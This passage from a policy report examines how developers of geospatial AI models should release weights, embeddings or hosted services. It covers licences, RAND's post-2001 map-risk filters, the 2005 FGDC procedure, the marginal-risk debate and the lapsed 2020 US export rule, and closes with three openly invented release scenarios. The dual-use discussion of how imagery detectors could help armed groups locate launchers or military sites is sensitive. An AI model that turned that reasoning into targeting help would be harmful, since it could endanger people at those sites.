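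Governments and companies can also control image feeds. Someone who has downloaded a ship detector still needs new images to find ships, so delaying those images by 24 hours makes the detector less useful for tracking them. The delay works only while no other supplier provides images sooner, and it does little to protect fixed sites.

Mistakes in restricting satellite imagery can be partly corrected. Planet withheld images for months and then released them. By then they had lost much of their news value, but the record was intact because the satellites had kept taking pictures. A company that has released too much can quickly stop the feed. It cannot recall the images customers already have, but those go out of date as aircraft and ships move.

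Developers cannot recall downloaded model weights either, and the weights stay useful much longer than images do. A detector that recognises a type of missile launcher today will probably recognise it in new images next year. Its developer can take down the download page, but anyone with a copy can keep using, adapting and sharing it.

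## Deciding how to release models, embeddings and services

The developer of a geospatial model can publish the weights (the trained parameters), publish only the embeddings the model produces, or keep the model on its own computers and answer requests. A cautious developer has reason to start with limited access, because it can widen access later but cannot recall published weights.

### What each kind of release lets a stranger do

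| Released | What a stranger can do | What the stranger still needs | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training data | train a detector for the labelled objects | images, a backbone, computing | stop adding labels |
| Embeddings for past years | find places that resemble a known example | one example | stop adding years |
| Backbone weights | adapt the model to any target | images, labels, some computing | withhold the next version |
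| Weights of a fine-tuned detector | find one kind of object straight away | images | withhold the next version |
| Hosted service | make the requests that the provider allows | an account | watch for abuse, refuse requests, close accounts |

Computing power is the smallest of these obstacles. Guerrero, of the software company Voxel51, describes running OlmoEarth on an ordinary MacBook to produce embeddings, then ranking satellite tiles by their similarity to a chosen tile.

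A developer that releases embeddings has unusual control because it chooses their spatial resolution and dates before anyone downloads them. For example, later training cannot recover the positions of lorries on a particular day from AlphaEarth's yearly embeddings. Releasing only embeddings also means some loss of accuracy for legitimate users, because they cannot fine-tune the model. Herzog and colleagues found that OlmoEarth's embeddings did as well as AlphaEarth's or better on three tasks when compared by the same simple method. OlmoEarth did substantially better after fine-tuning, which AlphaEarth's users cannot do.

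Ai2 released nearly everything in the table for OlmoEarth, including fine-tuned models for mangroves, crops and forest-fire fuel. It also runs a hosted platform because, according to Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026), an open model is enough for organisations with strong engineering teams, but most environmental groups have neither the engineers nor the infrastructure to use one. Armies often have both, so publishing weights without a platform may help a defence ministry more than a conservation charity.

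Still, some civilian users need the weights themselves. A ranger service may not want to send the locations of rare animals to a foreign company's servers. A hosted model can disappear as suddenly as Planet's images of Iran did, and for the same reasons, so a newsroom covering a war may need a copy on its own computer that nobody else can switch off.

### Why a tuned detector can matter more than its backbone

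A backbone can't detect a specific object until someone trains it to. A group that wants to find a particular missile launcher might need 500 labelled examples. At ten minutes to find and check each one, labelling would take about 83 hours and require someone who can tell that launcher from a fuel lorry. The group would then have to tune the model and test it on real terrain to measure how often it raises false alarms. If a detector for that launcher has already been published, the group can skip all of this and needs only images.

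Keeping the labels secret does little good if the developer publishes the detector, because its weights already contain most of what it learned from them. The size of a release is also a poor guide to its danger. For example, a small output layer can give Prithvi a new task in orbit. If someone trained a similar layer on missile launchers and published it alongside a harmless public backbone, users could combine the two into a military detector.

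A detector saves its users more work when the labels it was trained on are scarce. Anyone can already download thousands of labelled images of military aircraft, so a new aircraft detector might save a competent team a few days. A detector would save far more time if it was trained on former intelligence analysts' labels to find a type of radar that appears in only a dozen public images.

A backbone poses a broader danger than a detector, because people can adapt it to targets its developer never thought of. But several good backbones are already public, so releasing another will usually add little to what an attacker could do, while the first good detector for a hard target could add a lot.

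### What the licences say

| Release | Terms |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 weights | custom licence with a clause on military use and espionage |
| OlmoEarth weights | custom licence that reportedly bars military and extractive-industry use |
| OlmoEarth training data | CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with credit |
| AlphaEarth embeddings | CC BY 4.0 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 weights | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on purpose |
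| Some of Google's Earth AI models | access for selected testers |

Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) forbids any activity subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting weapons and military services. It also forbids "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes", and lists nuclear applications, espionage and guns. This could mean that Meta bars all military use, or that the list only gives examples of what sanctions and export rules already prohibit. In the second case, an allied army whose work broke none of those rules could use the model. Under the licence, the courts of California would settle any dispute.

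The licence also requires anyone who passes on DINOv3, or a model built from it, to do so under the same terms. Meta can end the agreement with a user who breaks those terms, and that user must then delete the model. But users do not have to report their use of DINOv3 or let anyone inspect it, and Meta states that it processes no information about that use, so it would have to learn of a breach from a published paper, a leak or a journalist.

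Ai2's *OlmoEarth-v1-Large*, the description that accompanies the largest OlmoEarth model, names an "OlmoEarth Artifact License" and refers users to Ai2's guidelines on responsible use. According to Guerrero's summary, the licence bans military and extractive-industry use, but its exact wording, which would decide the hard cases, may be narrower or broader. The ban on extractive-industry use is unusual and reflects Ai2's environmental aims more than concern about weapons.

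The training data carries no such ban. Ai2 released it under CC BY 4.0, and that licence would allow an arms manufacturer to train a similar model on the same images. Because training is cheap, the ban on the weights would hinder that manufacturer very little.

Ai2 has also tried matching licence terms to risk. Its earlier ImpACT licences came in low-, medium- and high-risk versions. Users of medium-risk material could share what they built from it outside their organisation, but not the original, while users of high-risk material could share neither. That distinction would suit geospatial models, because what people build from a model can be much more dangerous than the model itself.

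### Who obeys a licence

A hostile state has little reason to obey a licence that prohibits military use. It can download the model through an intermediary, and a judgment from a Californian court will not make its army delete the files. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from a leading military research institute, had built an intelligence tool on Llama, Meta's open language model, whose terms prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but the researchers still had their copy of the model.

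Companies are much easier to influence. A defence contractor has lawyers who read licences and customers who ask whether its software is lawful, so it will probably avoid using DINOv3 in a targeting product. But it can use Prithvi instead, which has no clause against this use. Switching takes some time and perhaps reduces accuracy, but the armed forces it supplies still get their detector.

Universities are often unsure what a ban on military use covers. An army engineering unit that maps flooded roads is doing relief work, but a cautious administrator might call it military. A laboratory that counts destroyed tanks to check a government's claims is studying warfare without taking part in it. If a university's lawyers refuse permission whenever they are unsure, a ban aimed at armies will mostly stop researchers. A licence with written exceptions for disaster relief, journalism and human-rights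 work would avoid much of this problem.

A licence can still be useful because it gives a developer grounds to cut off a company that openly breaks the terms, and lets the developer make clear to employees and partners what it will not support. But evaluators should give the licence almost no weight when estimating what a hostile army could do.

### RAND's three filters

American officials faced a similar decision about maps after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some federal agencies hurriedly removed geographic data from their websites, and officials then had trouble explaining which removals were justified. The US Geological Survey and the agency now called NGA asked the research organisation RAND to work out how much the data could help an attacker.

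RAND's researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geographic information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. They judged each by what an attacker would need to know and by whether the same information was available elsewhere, drawing on a sample of more than 300 non-federal sources.

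| Finding | Share of 629 datasets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | under 6% | at most 37 |
| Useful and not readily available elsewhere | under 1% | at most 6 |
| Essential to an attack | none | 0 |

Agencies had already withdrawn the few datasets in the second row. The team deliberately chose datasets that looked suspicious, so the share among all federal data was probably even lower.

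The numbers are low for two reasons. Attackers have plenty of information for choosing a target, but most of it comes from sources other than government maps. They have very little for planning the assault itself, because maps seldom show control rooms, guards or current security practices. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, a short version of the study, add that attackers would more likely turn to direct observation, trade journals or people who know the type of facility. Attackers can also change the plan to fit what they know, for example by attacking from a distance or using a larger weapon if they lack a building's layout.

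RAND made an exception for data that reveals a weak point few people know about, such as a choke point in a power grid. The main substation in the earlier example was such a choke point.

The researchers turned their method into three filters. An official asks whether the information is useful for choosing or attacking a target, then whether it is unique, and finally whether the security gained by restricting it outweighs the benefits society would lose. Those benefits are easy to overlook. Fishing crews need charts of offshore platforms to avoid hitting them, and people who live near a chemical plant have reason to know where it is. RAND admitted that nobody had a good way to quantify such benefits.

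### The decision tree of 2005

The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) made the filters into a procedure that any organisation could follow. The committee coordinates mapping across the US government. An organisation may restrict its data only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Do the data help someone choose a specific target, or plan and carry out an attack on it?
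2. Is the sensitive information hard to observe and missing from open sources?
3. Do the security costs of publishing outweigh the benefits to society?

If any answer is no, the process ends and the data stay public. If all three answers are yes, the organisation first considers changing the data, for example by removing a sensitive detail or making the map coarser. It restricts access only if this would not work. It also records its reasons so that others can challenge the decision or revisit it when circumstances change.

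The committee advises organisations to brief security specialists on the risks of geographic data and on alternative sources before consulting them, because these specialists tend to overestimate the risk and are unlikely to know how many other sources exist. The committee also warns that organisations can undo each other's decisions. For example, a city gains nothing by hiding its water mains if the regional utility publishes them.

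This procedure is harder to apply to a model than to a dataset. An official can check whether the facts in a dataset are available elsewhere. But a detector can be applied to places nobody has photographed yet, so answering the second question requires comparing its performance with that of other available tools on the same task. Removing sensitive details is also less reliable for a model. Deleting a street from a map removes it from that map, but testers with modest resources restored much of what the developers of the genetic model Evo 2 had tried to leave out.

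The bigger gap is in how the old procedure handles new sensitive information created by combining data from different sources. RAND excluded such information from its study. The committee said that it posed "special challenges" and advised organisations to ask whoever had supplied the sensitive parts. Developers build foundation models to combine sources, and OlmoEarth's training set comes with no list of people to ask. A developer using the old procedure should therefore test what the model can do together with public maps and images, even if each component has passed on its own.

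### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Twenty years later, RAND's question about uniqueness returned in the debate over open-weight language models as the question of marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should judge an open model against existing tools such as search engines. They proposed that any claim of danger identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of what the open model adds, and consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. They examined earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk.

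The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar position in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

The question about defences is a useful addition to RAND's filters because two models with the same uplift could call for different release decisions, depending on how well the targets can be protected. An army can counter a better launcher detector by hiding its launchers in sheds or under nets and moving them often. A power company cannot move a substation, though it can build a back-up supply.

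Critics object that the argument always favours openness, because each release is used to justify the next, as in the hypothetical series of four releases. The opposite argument, that a model should stay closed because a rival has withdrawn its own, never arises for open weights.

The argument also tempts developers to count models that do not exist yet. Suppose ten developers could each build the same detector, and each independently has a 10% chance of deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one does is

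1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A developer who sees that figure may decide to publish the detector first, reasoning that it will come out anyway. If all ten reason this way, the chance of release rises from 65% to 100%, even though nine out of ten would have preferred to wait.

The objection doesn't refute the availability argument, but it is a reason to define "available" strictly. An alternative should count as available only if it exists today, the actor in question can get and run it, and it performs about as well after the same amount of tuning.

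It should also be independent. RAND noticed that some of the non-federal maps in its sample had been copied from federal ones. Counting such a copy as an alternative source is circular. A developer makes the same mistake if it justifies releasing a new model by pointing to detectors that other people built from its last one.

### The American export rule of 2020

The United States has once tried to control this kind of software directly. On 6 January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring a licence to export certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada (*Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery*, 2020). According to *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), by the American law firm Akin Gump, this was the first export control on dual-use goods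 to name a kind of AI software explicitly.

The rule covered only software designed for training a deep convolutional network to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of measured points, as from a laser scanner). The software also had to do all four of these things:

- let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or house, on screen
- adjust the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
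- train the network on them
- find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

Akin Gump found some of this hard to interpret. The export regulations did not define "geospatial", which might cover a car's laser scanner or a security camera on a roof. "Rotational pattern" might describe something that most image-recognition software does. The bureau did not explain which particular security problem it was addressing.

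The rule applied to laboratories as well as sales departments. Showing the source code to a foreign colleague inside the United States counted as an export, so an engineer on a work visa could need a licence to see code they had written. Canadians and permanent residents were exempt. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, alerted its staff to the requirement in *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*.

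The bureau had used a temporary category, under which a control lasts one year. It could extend the control twice if the government asked other countries to adopt it through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The government did so within the first year. But according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the pandemic kept the group from formally meeting in 2020 and left too little time for the proposal in 2021. The bureau extended the control to 6 January 2023, the last extension it could make without a special finding by a senior official.

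The control appears to have lapsed on that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of such items, gives it as the day the software would lose its special status and records no later amendment. CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the table was unchanged in June 2026. The software is still listed, but this doesn't show that the control is still in force, because the table also lists an epoxy resin whose date passed in 2016. Most exports of software that has lost its special status need no licence, but selling it to a sanctioned buyer can still be illegal.

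The control depended on allies, who barely had a chance to discuss it before it expired. Nothing in these documents suggests that officials decided the software was harmless.

Even in full force, the rule would have missed most of today's models. OlmoEarth is a transformer rather than a convolutional network, and its weights come without an interface for marking examples. Pixxel's one-click search tool has such an interface but does not train a model. American export rules also generally exempt software that its developer has published for anyone to download. A rule based on what the software can find, and how well, would last longer, but someone would have to test the software.

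### Three invented releases

The three questions from 2005 still work for models if the second is answered with a performance test. In the examples below, each developer fine-tunes its model and the best public model with the same budget and compares them on harmless stand-in sites. All the figures are invented.

| | 10 m land-cover model | High-resolution backbone | Tuned vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|---|
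| Test targets found | 61% | 66% | 78% |
| Found by best public model | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| Plausible range of the gain | −4 to 6 points | 4 to 18 points | 29 to 47 points |
| Civilian groups that would use it | 2,000 | 400 | 25 |
| Of these, groups a hosted service could serve | 1,200 | 340 | 20 |

The last two rows matter because restricting a model may remove only a small part of its benefit to users. If a hosted service can serve 340 of 400 groups, only the other 60 lose out when the weights are kept private.

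A university has trained a land-cover model on free Sentinel images. The model might help someone find a new runway, so the answer to the first question is a weak yes. It does no better than public models, so the answer to the second is no and the procedure ends. The university should publish the weights, the data and the maps. A ban on military use would protect almost nobody and might discourage a civil-defence agency from using the model.

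The procedure ends before it considers the benefits, but they are easy to name. Herzog and colleagues list warnings about the causes of deforestation in the Amazon, crop maps of small African farms, and estimates of vegetation dryness that help fire services decide where to send crews. Mongabay's *Democratizing AI for conservation* (2026) describes OlmoEarth as a way for conservation groups to make sense of more data than they could otherwise handle. A restricted release would lose 800 of the 2,000 groups without improving security.

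A company trained the high-resolution backbone on unlabelled half-metre images. After tuning, it finds noticeably more military sites than any public model, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. The third is difficult to answer. Relief agencies could use the backbone to find collapsed buildings after an earthquake, and reporters could use it to check how much of a town an army has destroyed. The 60 groups that need the weights include some of the most exposed, such as local newsrooms that cannot risk sending their searches through a foreign company.

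Before restricting access, the company should consider whether it can release a modified version. It could train a smaller copy and publish it after confirming that, even with tuning, it does no better than existing public models. This would give the 60 groups something useful without giving an attacker anything beyond what those public models offer. The company could run the full model as a hosted service and review the arrangement after a year.

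By then public models may have caught up, and the company could reasonably publish the weights. It should also report the total gain over a frozen set of ordinary tools. If public models improved because of the company's own small copy, the company should leave that copy out of the comparison.

**The vehicle detector.** A start-up has hired former military analysts to label 30,000 vehicles in images at 0.3 m resolution. Its detector can tell a missile launcher from a lorry, a distinction that models cannot learn from public vehicle datasets. An armed group with purchased images could use the detector within hours of obtaining it. The answers to the first two questions are clearly yes.

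The start-up should keep both the weights and the labels private, even though the detector has legitimate uses. Investigators could count armoured vehicles near a border to check a government's denial that it is preparing an invasion, and reporters could test an army's claims about its losses. But there are only 25 such groups in this example, and 20 could use a hosted service. Restricting the weights would leave the other five without access, while publishing them would help every army and militia with suitable images for as long as the launchers stay in service.

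It could still publish a simpler detector that marks every vehicle without naming its type. That is enough to show a relief agency which roads are blocked. It should train this detector separately, without the military labels. If it only merged the categories in the existing detector's output, the network might still separate launchers from lorries internally, and someone could recover the distinction with a few labelled examples.

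The start-up could offer hosted access to investigators it has checked, limited to images more than two weeks old. They could use it to study last month's losses, but not to settle a dispute about yesterday's strike. The start-up would also see what its users were investigating, and a government could demand those records. It cannot delete them all, because it needs some record of searches to detect impostors. Newsrooms that cannot accept this would have to keep counting tanks manually.
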